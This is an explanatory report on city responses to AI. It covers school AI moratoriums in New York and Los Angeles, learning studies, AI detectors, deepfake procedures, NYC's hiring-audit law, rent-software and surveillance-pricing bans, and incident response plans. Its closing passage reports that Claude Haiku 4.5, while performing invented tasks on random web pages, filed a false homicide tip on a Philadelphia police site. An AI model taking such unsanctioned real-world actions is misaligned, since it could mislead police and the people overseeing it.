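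New York City Public Schools (2026) released AI guidelines in March, but Hidalgo (2026) writes in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* that they "restricted nothing". By June, 29 of the 51 city council members had signed a letter complaining that the guidelines neglected pupils' privacy and that parents and teachers hadn't been involved enough, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026).

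On September 2, eight days before classes began, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on pupil-facing generative AI from the programme for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the school system's pupils. Campaigners had wanted a two-year moratorium, according to *Mamdani to New York City kids* (Gioino, 2026). Up to 50,000 high-school pupils may join one of five pilots, most of which limit use to between 15 and 45 minutes a week. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work or decide who moves up a year. Pupils with disabilities keep their assistive technology.

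The city said it would remove or disable the AI in 38 programs already in use but didn't name them. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials have admitted they have little hard data on how much AI schools use. Samuels acknowledged that other programs might contain AI, particularly after updates. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, objected that teachers shouldn't have to work out whether their software complies. The mayor said that none of the pilot programs was a chatbot (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2026), but Gould reports that some of them include one.

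The hardest program to change was Google Search. In early November Google announced that schools that ban AI would lose access to Search early in 2027, because the two are "deeply integrated". In *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*, Gould (2026) reports that Mamdani accused the company of using monopoly power to force AI into schools, and that Google replied that Search and its Gemini chatbot would be off by default and schools could turn on whichever they wanted. This gives schools a choice, but not the option New York was asking for, which is search without AI. Google's technical argument is weak because its competitor DuckDuckGo already lets people turn AI off.

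By December 3 the city had used a workaround to turn off the AI features in Google Search, according to *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (Zimmer, 2026). Officials were considering other search engines but gave no date for a decision. Leaving Google altogether would take years because the school system has 1.3 million Chromebooks and its teachers set work through Google Classroom. Naveed Hasan, a member of the panel, suggested contract terms to stop vendors from changing features during a contract.

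### Los Angeles and "Ed"

The Los Angeles school district began with much more enthusiasm. In 2023 it hired a small startup, AllHere, to build a chatbot called Ed that would answer families' questions about grades, attendance and school buses. The district launched Ed in March 2024. Three months later AllHere ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched Ed off. Education Week (2026) values the project at $6 million. The district had paid $3 million of that, according to The Blaze's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns months after FBI raids home and office* (2026).

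A former AllHere engineer, Chris Whiteley, told the education news site The 74 that Ed had also mishandled pupils' data. He said it included personal details in prompts unnecessarily, shared them with other companies and sent most requests to servers abroad, against the district's own rules. The district's inspector general opened an investigation. The district would have had to inspect the prompts the software was sending to discover any of this, because a privacy clause would not have revealed it.

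In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. They allege that she cheated investors out of nearly $10 million (Fittes, 2024, *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege*). According to the indictment, she claimed revenue of $3.7 million for 2020 when the true figure was about $11,000, and listed New York City's schools as a customer when they weren't. A district can check whether another district is a vendor's customer by calling it. In April 2025 Smith-Griffin was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*, but reports of an outcome are hard to find.

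The FBI searched the home and office of Los Angeles schools superintendent Alberto Carvalho in February 2026, and he resigned in June. He has denied wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026). Some reports link the searches to AllHere, but the authorities have not given a reason.

On September 1, 2026, the Los Angeles Unified School District surprised its own board by announcing that it was blocking all generative AI on students' laptops and tablets, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). In November, it also blocked Google's AI summaries using another company's filter, according to *'We Won': LAUSD Defies Google by Blocking AI Overviews* (International Business Times UK, 2026). The district describes that block as temporary.

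### How many districts have rules

Pupils have taken up AI faster than most districts have responded to it. Surveys published by the research institute RAND in September 2025 found that 54% of pupils and 53% of teachers in the main subjects used AI for school. Only 45% of principals reported having any school or district policy on it, and more than 80% of pupils said no teacher had taught them how to use AI for schoolwork. RAND had earlier found that 48% of districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year before, and that low-poverty districts were much more likely to have done so than high-poverty ones.

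The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, reported higher figures for the 2024–25 school year, with 86% of pupils and 85% of teachers using AI. It counted personal use as well as schoolwork, which probably explains much of the difference. Just under half of teachers had received any training on AI, and 11% had learned what to do if a pupil's use of AI seemed harmful. These surveys predate the moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles, and pupils' use has probably grown since.

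### What happens to learning

The clearest warning comes from a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school and published in 2025. In four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and the pupils then practised. Some classes used only their books and notes, some used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some used a tutor version given teachers' hints and told not to reveal answers. Everyone then took an exam without help.

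During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with books, and pupils with the tutor version scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower than the book group. The tutor's users did about as well as the book group, so the tutor's instructions prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain. Many pupils asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer, and it was wrong about half the time. Better models now make fewer mistakes, but a chatbot that is always right would make copying more tempting.

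Other trials found learning gains. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, and swapped the order for half of them. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The course instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to follow. But students took the tests right after the lessons, and Harvard students are more motivated than most 13-year-olds.

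A 2025 trial by Google and the British company Eedi is closer to an ordinary classroom. It involved 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools, and human tutors approved every message the AI drafted. Pupils who got this help solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, versus 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. The trial was small, and both companies have a product to sell. In a larger 2026 study, Angel Chung, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 800 high-school pupils in Taiwan the same AI tutor for a programming course. The half whose problems adapted in difficulty to their progress scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam than the rest, a modest but useful gain.

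Mamdani said in September that he had yet to see a study, apart from industry-sponsored ones, showing that AI benefits elementary or middle-school pupils. That is roughly right for tools that children use themselves, but the best evidence for younger pupils concerns a tool for adults. In a 2024 trial with about 1,800 pupils, Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford gave tutors live AI suggestions. Pupils whose tutors received them were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. New York's moratorium still allows that kind of use if the tool passes review.

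### Why a detector's score is weak evidence

AI detectors estimate from the wording whether a machine wrote a text. The early ones were poor. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which on average wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written. The best recent tools are far more accurate. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested four detectors in 2025. The best, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, while a free open-source one wrongly flagged roughly a third or more of the human-written texts.

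Even a good detector will wrongly flag many essays if a district uses it on every one. Suppose 20,000 pupils each hand in 20 essays a year, and 90% of the essays are honest. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest essays would produce 3,600 false flags a year, and one that wrongly flags 0.1% would still produce 360. With the 1% detector, an honest pupil has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag in a year if the errors are random. They probably aren't, so a pupil with an unusual style could be flagged repeatedly.

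The score also can't show what the pupil did. She may have written the essay herself and used AI to fix the grammar, which some teachers allow, but she has no way to rebut the score.

Schools can get better evidence than a detector's flag by checking how a pupil produced the work. In Hingham, Massachusetts, a detector flagged a pupil's history project in 2023, and his teacher then checked the document's revision history. The pupil had spent 52 minutes on the project, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours, and the project cited books that don't exist. His parents sued over the punishment, and in November 2024 a federal judge declined to order the school to undo it. A district could likewise use a flag only to prompt a teacher to look at drafts and ask the pupil to explain the argument. Having pupils write more in class would reduce the need for both detectors and follow-up checks.

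### Monitoring software and companion chatbots

Many districts run software that scans pupils' accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. In Lawrence, Kansas, the Associated Press found in 2025 that staff had judged nearly two thirds of about 1,200 alerts over ten months to be nonissues, including more than 200 triggered by homework. The other alerts could include a child in danger, so this figure alone isn't enough to decide whether to keep the software. It suggests that a trained person should read each alert before anyone calls the police. Districts should also publish their share of false alarms.

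In CDT's survey, 42% of pupils said that they or a friend had used AI for mental-health support, for company or to escape from real life. A district can block companion chatbots (apps that imitate a friend or partner) on its own devices, but pupils will mostly use them on their phones. Training teachers to notice a pupil in trouble is therefore likely to protect more children than blocking the apps.

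### When pupils make sexual deepfakes

In CDT's survey for 2023–24, 15% of students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Schools have handled some cases badly. In August 2025, girls at a middle school in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, reported that boys were sharing AI-made nude pictures of them. The Associated Press reported that the district expelled one of the girls, aged 13, after she hit a boy who was showing the pictures on the school bus. The sheriff later charged two boys over the images.

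A written procedure makes that outcome less likely. San Francisco has sued the websites that make such images, but a school has to act within hours:

1. **Preserve evidence.** Staff write down usernames, links, times and witnesses, and secure any school device involved. They don't copy, forward or print the pictures, which may legally be child sexual abuse material even though they are fake. Police collect those.
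2. **Support the victim.** One named adult contacts her and her parents the same day and arranges counselling. If someone has to change classes or buses, the school moves the suspect.
3. **Remove the images.** The family can use Take It Down, a free service of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children that sends platforms a digital fingerprint so they can find copies. Under a separate federal law of the same name, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request since May 2026. British children can use a similar service, Report Remove.
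4. **Report.** The school tells the police, child-protection services where state law requires it, and its own officer for sex discrimination complaints. Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, received a tip in November 2023 and didn't tell the police. Investigators later counted 347 images and videos, and about 60 victims.
5. **Discipline.** The school investigates before it punishes anyone, and distinguishes the pupil who made the pictures from one who received them and told a teacher. In Almendralejo, Spain, a juvenile court in 2024 gave 15 pupils a year's probation and classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

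A district can rehearse this with invented names and time how long the first four steps take.

### Bans, managed use and what to measure

The Turkish trial supports restricting ordinary chatbots in class, and a ban is easier for teachers to explain than a list of approved prompts. But a school ban doesn't cover use at home, where pupils whose parents can supervise their use of a good AI tutor will keep that advantage, and pupils who copy answers may never learn why copying hurts them. Managed use at school could help both groups, but only with tools designed for teaching and a teacher who has time to supervise. A district without these would do better to keep chatbots away from younger pupils for now and teach older ones about AI.

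New York's pause is defensible on this evidence, but the city is unlikely to learn much from it. The moratorium began in every elementary and middle school at once, so there is no comparison group. Samuels promises a "limited evaluation plan" for the high-school pilots. The coalition advising the city is due to report in April 2027, before the school year ends.

The pilots could still produce good evidence. If more classes apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and give every class that applied the same end-of-year test, taken without AI. Detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 pupils in each group, and more when whole classes are assigned together. A medium-sized district could recruit enough pupils on its own, and small districts could combine theirs.

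A district can also take some useful measurements without running a trial. It can check 50 pupil laptops each term for AI features it thought it had disabled, count how many cheating accusations it overturns on appeal, and ask a sample of teachers what they would do about a deepfake. Homework grades are a poor measure, because the pupils in Turkey whose practice scores rose then did worse in the exam.

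## Regulating how private companies use AI

Private employers, landlords and shops also use software to make decisions that affect residents. Some cities have made companies publish test results for their software. Others have banned particular uses or sued companies under existing laws. All these approaches depend on facts that the company usually holds, such as how much weight a hiring manager gives to a software score.

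Most of this local experience is American, because the EU's common rules leave European cities little room to regulate companies' use of AI.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. Such a tool might score CVs or rank applicants by their answers to an online test. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, says an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices.

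An employer that wants to use a covered tool has to take these steps:

1. Each year, it hires an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result.
2. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, such as Black women.
3. The employer publishes a summary of the results on its website.
4. It tells applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool assesses.

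An applicant can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires the employer to provide it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination.

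Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results but sets no passing score. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.67 can post the result and keep using the tool. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite the published figure in court, so an employer with a bad result has good reason to keep it private.

Like error rates, the ratio is unreliable for small groups. Missing data can also hide a real gap. Suppose 400 men and 400 women state their sex, and the tool selects 120 of the men and 100 of the women, for a ratio of 0.83. Another 200 applicants leave the question blank. If they are 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selected 40 of these men and 10 of these women, the true ratio across all applicants is 0.69.

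According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may leave certain past periods out of the data for a Local Law 144 audit if they disclose the choice, and the rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it would probably have missed the problem at iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

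### How employers could opt out of the law

The best study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

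These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. A company with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, might have emailed its notices to applicants, or might have decided that the law didn't apply to it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a company that posts nothing is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

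Employers can say this because of how the city defined a covered tool. A tool is covered only if its score is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other single factor, or is used to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Suppose two companies buy the same CV-scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and work experience 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and experience 35% each, so it normally doesn't. Applicants see no difference, and the second company may never have written its weights down.

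The published audits are probably more favorable than the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would score below that threshold. Some auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published reports also left out a fifth of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups, because the rules allow omitting groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

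The law may still have done some good. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs, and an audit could prompt others to ask whether they need the software. But nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because there is no reliable list of who uses the tools.

### Two years of weak enforcement

The city did little to find out which employers were covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

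State auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32 companies where the department had found one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. The department had received only two complaints in two years. Staff on the city's 311 line sent only three of the auditors' 12 test calls about the law to the right place.

The low number of complaints (two) is weak evidence that employers were behaving well. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software scored her, and even if she complains, she may not reach anyone who can help. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing.

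The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more checks on its own initiative. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

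The definition that lets employers exempt themselves from the law appears to be unchanged, and published fines under it are still hard to find. A council member could ask the department how many employers with no posted audit it has contacted, since checking only published audits won't identify employers that are hiding one.

### How rent-setting software works

American cities have tried banning programs that tell landlords what rent to charge. A ban doesn't rely on companies to publish their own bad results, but the city still has to find out who is using the banned software.

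The best-known rent-setting products come from RealPage, a Texas company. Landlords have given it information that their competitors don't normally see, such as the rents tenants actually pay, when leases end and how many flats are empty. The software combined this with other landlords' data and recommended a rent for each flat, often daily.

Suppose five landlords own most of the large buildings in a neighbourhood and all use RealPage's software to set rents. One has 12 empty flats and would normally cut the rent from $2,600 to $2,450 to fill them. The software has data from the other landlords' leases, which show that tenants are renewing at close to $2,600 and that few flats will become free soon, so it recommends holding the price. If the others get similar advice, tenants lose the discounts competition would have produced, even though the landlords never discussed rents with each other.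 RealPage denies that its software fixes prices and points out that landlords can reject its recommendations.

San Francisco passed the first city ban on rent-setting software in 2024, and Philadelphia followed that October. Minneapolis and Berkeley passed bans in March 2025, and San Diego, Jersey City and Seattle did so later that year. Most of these laws target software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. San Francisco's law bans both selling and using the software, and lets the city attorney seek penalties of up to $1,000 per violation.

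These bans are hard to enforce because tenants see only the rent. They can't tell whether a building manager or software set it, or whether the software used public listings or competitors' leases. Without that information, a right to sue helps them little. Cases of a city fining a landlord under one of these laws are hard to find. A city could make enforcement easier by asking landlords to name their pricing software when they register a rental building or renew a licence.

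### RealPage's suit against Berkeley

RealPage sued Berkeley in federal court in April 2025, before the city's ordinance took effect. It argued that rent recommendations are advice protected by the First Amendment, and that the city was banning them because of misleading claims about the company. It also said its products no longer used competitors' nonpublic data.

The speech argument has some basis, since the Supreme Court has treated some restrictions on the use of commercial data as restrictions on speech. But a law doesn't violate the First Amendment just because people use words or numbers to carry out the conduct it forbids. Competitors can't defend a price-fixing agreement by calling the price list speech. A ban limited to pooling competitors' confidential data is therefore easier to defend than one that also covers recommendations based on public listings, because a landlord could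 lawfully read those listings herself.

Berkeley appears to have postponed enforcing its ban after RealPage sued, and a ruling on the company's speech claim is hard to find. If the city did postpone enforcement without a ruling, RealPage got the delay it wanted, and other cities learned little about whether their own bans would survive a legal challenge. In November 2025, RealPage brought a similar challenge against New York State's ban, which also covers public data.

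### Do the bans lower rents?

The available evidence concerns the software and suggests a modest effect on rents. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using it raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad ones, as a better-informed manager might. They also found signs of coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the average rent in buildings with the software. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost at about $70 a month. These estimates are 1.25% and 3.5% of a $2,000 rent, enough to matter to tenants but too little to explain why housing in San Francisco is expensive.

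Good evidence on whether a city ban on rent-setting software lowers rents is hard to find. Rents in San Francisco rose quickly in 2025, the year after its ban, but the AI boom was bringing well-paid workers to the city at the same time. A fair test would compare buildings that had used the software with similar buildings that hadn't, before and after the ban, and make the same comparison in a nearby city without a ban. Researchers would need to know which buildings used the software, which is another reason to collect that information.

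The bans may also matter less now that RealPage has agreed to settle a Justice Department antitrust case, which it did in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The proposed settlement would stop its software from using competing landlords' nonpublic data to set current rents, and would limit the software's training to data at least a year old. A city ban could still apply to RealPage's competitors, or protect tenants if the federal restrictions lapse.

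### New York City's ban on surveillance pricing

On November 12, 2026, the New York City Council voted 44–5 to ban surveillance pricing, in which an algorithm uses personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing. Seattle had adopted a similar ban a month earlier, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026).

In one case the council cited, a television on Target's app cost $499 or $599 depending on where the customer's phone was. A whistleblower from a ride-hailing company said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. However, Smalley writes that public evidence of surveillance pricing is limited. Kim (2026) reports in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that many of the suspected companies deny using it.

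The bill defines personal data broadly, as anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) describes the main exceptions:

| A business may | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward members of a loyalty programme for past purchases | They opted in, and the business doesn't combine their purchases with other personal data |
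| Give discounts to veterans, teachers or older people | The customer volunteers this status, and the business doesn't infer it |
| Use a customer's location to calculate a delivery or trip fee | The customer provides the location |
| Price insurance, or use a credit report to assess creditworthiness | None listed |

The city can fine a business up to $1,000 per violation. Kim reports that each transaction can count separately, so a retailer that mispriced 20,000 orders could owe up to $20 million. A business that has fewer than 15 locations nationwide and operates mainly in physical premises in the city can avoid a fine for a first violation by fixing the problem and refunding customers within 30 days.

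Uber objected that the ban would make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers. Its food-delivery app lets restaurants offer discounts based on customers' past searches and orders. Council speaker Julie Menin replied that the law would not affect discounts. Uber seems partly right under the bill's terms. A restaurant could still reward regular customers through a loyalty programme, but a discount based on someone's searches doesn't fit the exceptions described above.

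That restriction is meant to stop shops from disguising a surcharge as a discount. Suppose a shop raises the price of a $10 item to $12 and sends a $2 coupon to everyone except customers whose data suggests they won't compare prices. Customers with the coupon still pay $10, while the others pay $2 more. The parallel state bill, published by the New York State Senate, tries to prevent this by requiring a "genuine reduction in price". The city would still have to work out what the shop would have charged without the coupons.

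Business groups made broader objections. The Partnership for New York City warned that the legal risk would discourage even lawful discounts, and that a second law on top of the state's would be a burden. The two bills now define surveillance pricing in nearly the same words, which weakens the complaint about a second law. The tech trade group NetChoice argued that the original draft's definition of "surveillance technology" would cover basic equipment in modern shops.

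EPIC (2026), a privacy group, wanted to delete that term for a different reason. The first draft covered only data "collected through surveillance technology", so the city would have had to prove both how a company got the data and how it used the data. The definition in the final bill omits the phrase.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the ban, but intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) listed it as awaiting his signature on December 4. Under the city charter, if he does nothing for 30 days, it becomes law without his signature, which would be around December 12. It takes effect a year after becoming law. No company appears to have challenged it in court yet. The state bill, which the legislature passed in June, was also unsigned in mid-November.

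### How the city could catch a violation

Two people can compare prices by opening the same app in the same shop. A difference would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove that personal data caused it. One study cited by the council found price differences of up to 23% on Instacart, a grocery-delivery platform, according to The Chief's *Council bans companies from pricing based on personal data* (2026). Instacart said it had varied prices at random and used no personal data, in which case the council's new ban on pricing based on personal data would not have prevented the differences.

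The city could tell random prices from personalised ones by creating test accounts that differ in only one respect. For example, 200 accounts might have a history of buying baby food and another 200 might not, with phones, addresses and times matched. If the first group consistently saw higher prices for milk, the city would have grounds to demand the company's pricing records.

The bill also requires companies that use surveillance pricing or custom discounts to let city shoppers ask which personal data the companies considered and how. That will help when companies answer honestly. At a council hearing on the bill, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asked the council to let consumers sue, but the bill's summary describes only enforcement by the department. The bill's results will therefore depend heavily on how many investigations the department can staff.

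Regulators elsewhere have relied more on disclosure. Since 2022, EU law has required online shops to tell customers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. New York State adopted a similar requirement in 2025, and a federal judge dismissed a retail group's free-speech challenge to it that October. In August 2026 the FTC proposed guidance under which companies would often have to explain what data they used. A notice requirement is easier to defend in court, but customers with few alternatives, such as someone who needs a ride home at midnight, may still have to pay the price.

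### Suing websites that make fake nude images

A city can sometimes sue under existing law instead of passing a new ordinance. In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. His office counted more than 200 million visits to the sites in the first half of that year.

Chiu used California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the city attorneys of the state's largest cities sue over any unlawful business practice, including one that involves AI. The city argued that the sites broke state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, intimate images shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material. A court can order a business to stop the practice and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

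The evidence was easier to get than in a hiring or pricing case because the sites advertised what they did. Finding the people responsible was harder. Some defendants were in Estonia and the United Kingdom, and the city had to list others as unknown. A foreign operator may also ignore an American judgment unless it has money or a supplier in the United States.

By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible from California. One company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites. A later count of how many sites stayed closed is hard to find. A site that blocks visitors from California is still open to people elsewhere, and to a teenager in San Francisco who hides her location with a VPN.

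Operators can reopen under a new address because they still have the software. In July 2025 the publication Indicator reported that 85 such sites had together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month over the previous six months, so plenty of alternatives remained. The figure doesn't show whether the lawsuit reduced traffic, because the city had counted visits to a smaller group of sites.

Indicator also found that 62 of the 85 sites used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. A city attorney could send the addresses of sites that a court has found unlawful to these suppliers and to payment companies, and check each month whether the same operators have returned. This would cost less than filing a new lawsuit each time, but it would work only if the companies cooperated.

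In Europe, national regulators have more power to act than cities do. In October 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the operator of one such service, Clothoff, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority didn't have to prove a separate offence for each picture, but its order had the same weakness against an operator based abroad.

Many American cities can't copy San Francisco's suit, because their states give them no comparable power. Even New York City has less freedom to sue. Its consumer department can sue over deceptive practices, but WilmerHale explains that it must complete a long rulemaking process before it can challenge an "unconscionable" one, such as taking unfair advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge. The UNCAP Act, a bill introduced on November 12, would let the department act faster.

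### Choosing between disclosure, a ban and a lawsuit

| Measure | What the city must detect | What it must prove | How a company can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure, as for hiring software | An employer that uses a covered tool and has published no audit | That the tool's score counted enough to bring it under the law | Claim that the score was a minor factor |
| Ban on rent-setting software | The software behind an ordinary-looking rent | That it used the kind of data the law forbids | Switch to a product that the law doesn't cover |
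| Ban on surveillance pricing | Different prices for the same thing | That an algorithm used personal data and no exception applies | Call the difference a random test or a discount |
| Lawsuit over fake nudes | A website that openly sells the service | Who runs it, and which existing law it breaks | Hide the owner and reopen elsewhere |

New York City's mandatory disclosure rule is almost as hard to enforce as a ban, even though disclosure seems like the mildest measure. Before the city can fine an employer for not publishing an audit, it has to show how the employer made its hiring decisions. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that gives applicants a simplified score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and publishing all the audits in one place.

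The city could go further and require every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement on whether it uses such software. The threshold could exempt a small shop that hires two people a year. A covered employer that filed nothing would be breaking the law, and inspectors could check a random sample of the "no" answers against vendors' customer lists. If they checked 30 of 1,000 employers that answered "no" and found that six were customers, the department would know it had a serious problem without waiting for a complaint.

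A ban makes more sense when the city objects to the practice itself than when it wants companies to do it better. Hiring software might be fairer than the manager it replaces, so a city has reason to test it before forbidding it. Charging someone more because her phone battery is low is much harder to justify. But a city that bans a practice it can't observe should also pay for investigators and test accounts, or only honest companies will comply.

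Lawsuits are well suited to conduct that is already illegal and easy to document. A city can start one without a council vote, but each lawsuit reaches only the companies it names, and a small city attorney's office may not be able to afford a long case against a foreign operator. Several cities could share the cost of the investigation and bring their claims together where state law allows.

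## Recording AI incidents and preparing for AI-enabled attacks

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. A city can't correct harms that nobody reports. New York's hiring-software law drew two complaints in two years, and failures in a city's own systems can also go unreported. A city that logs incidents in one place can notice repeated failures, such as a chatbot that had misled one tenant last month and has now misled six.

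### From a report to a decision

The GovAI Coalition offers its members a template for an incident response plan. San José, where the coalition began, has published the plan it uses, the *AI Incident Response Plan*, last updated in July 2024.

Take a city that uses AI to translate public notices. A water main breaks, and the Vietnamese version of the alert leaves out the instruction to boil tap water. Under San José's procedure, the response would go like this:

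1. A resident emails the city. Staff, contractors and outside organisations can report the same way.
2. The city privacy officer decides whether the problem needs a formal response. Triggers include falling accuracy, suspected bias, broken human oversight, harm to someone's livelihood and the discovery that a public AI model has trained on confidential city data. Staff should lean towards finding harm, and even a small, easily fixed inconvenience counts.
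3. The response team grades the incident, limits the damage and preserves the evidence.
4. Staff find the cause, then test and approve the system before anyone uses it again.
5. The team writes down what went wrong and sets due dates for the repairs to policy or training.

| Level | Typical problem | Who manages it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Occasional wrong recommendations that don't touch areas such as civil rights or work | The response team and the system's owner |
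| Medium | Regular errors, or a system that sometimes won't let staff override it | The chief information officer joins |
| High | Privacy violations, harmful bias or failed oversight, usually with evidence of harm to health care, jobs or civil rights | The city manager's office, elected officials and public relations join |

San José's plan calls for a risk matrix but doesn't include one, so two officials could rate the water alert differently. One might rate it high because people could fall ill, while another might rate it low because the tool made a single mistake and nobody is ill yet.

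The plan is also vague about who can switch a system off. The response team may take any steps it considers necessary, but no individual is responsible for switching a system off, and the instruction to pause a system comes late, alongside the search for the root cause. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that this search can take weeks. It recommends writing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment. For the translation tool, that plan might be a single sentence telling the duty officer to turn it off and phone the interpreters on the attached list.

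The team has no deadline for telling the people affected either. It decides what to release after consulting lawyers and public affairs staff. A city could set its own deadlines according to the harm, such as one hour for unsafe water and five working days for a resident whose benefits decision may be wrong.

The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA), written for state agencies, defines an incident more broadly, as any event that compromises an AI system's security, accuracy, compliance or proper functioning. Staff therefore don't have to establish that anyone was harmed. ODGA's accompanying *AI Incident Response Plan Form* has fields for the date of the incident and the date someone discovered it. The gap between them is probably the most useful number in the file, because it shows how long the city's errors go unnoticed.

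No city is well known for publishing a running log of its AI incidents. San José's plan encourages staff to share past incidents with users but doesn't require a public list. A city could publish a quarterly list that names nobody and gives, for each incident, the system involved, the severity, the number of people affected, the number of days until discovery, and how the problem was fixed. A city that uses 80 AI tools and reports no incidents in a year probably isn't looking for them.

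### The false tip in Philadelphia

San José's procedure covers AI that the city or its contractors use. In July 2026, Philadelphia police had a problem with an AI system that belonged to someone else.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where police collect tips about open homicide cases. On July 18 the model filled in the site's tip form and indicated that it might have information about a murder listed there. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* that the tip was filtered as spam and never reached detectives.

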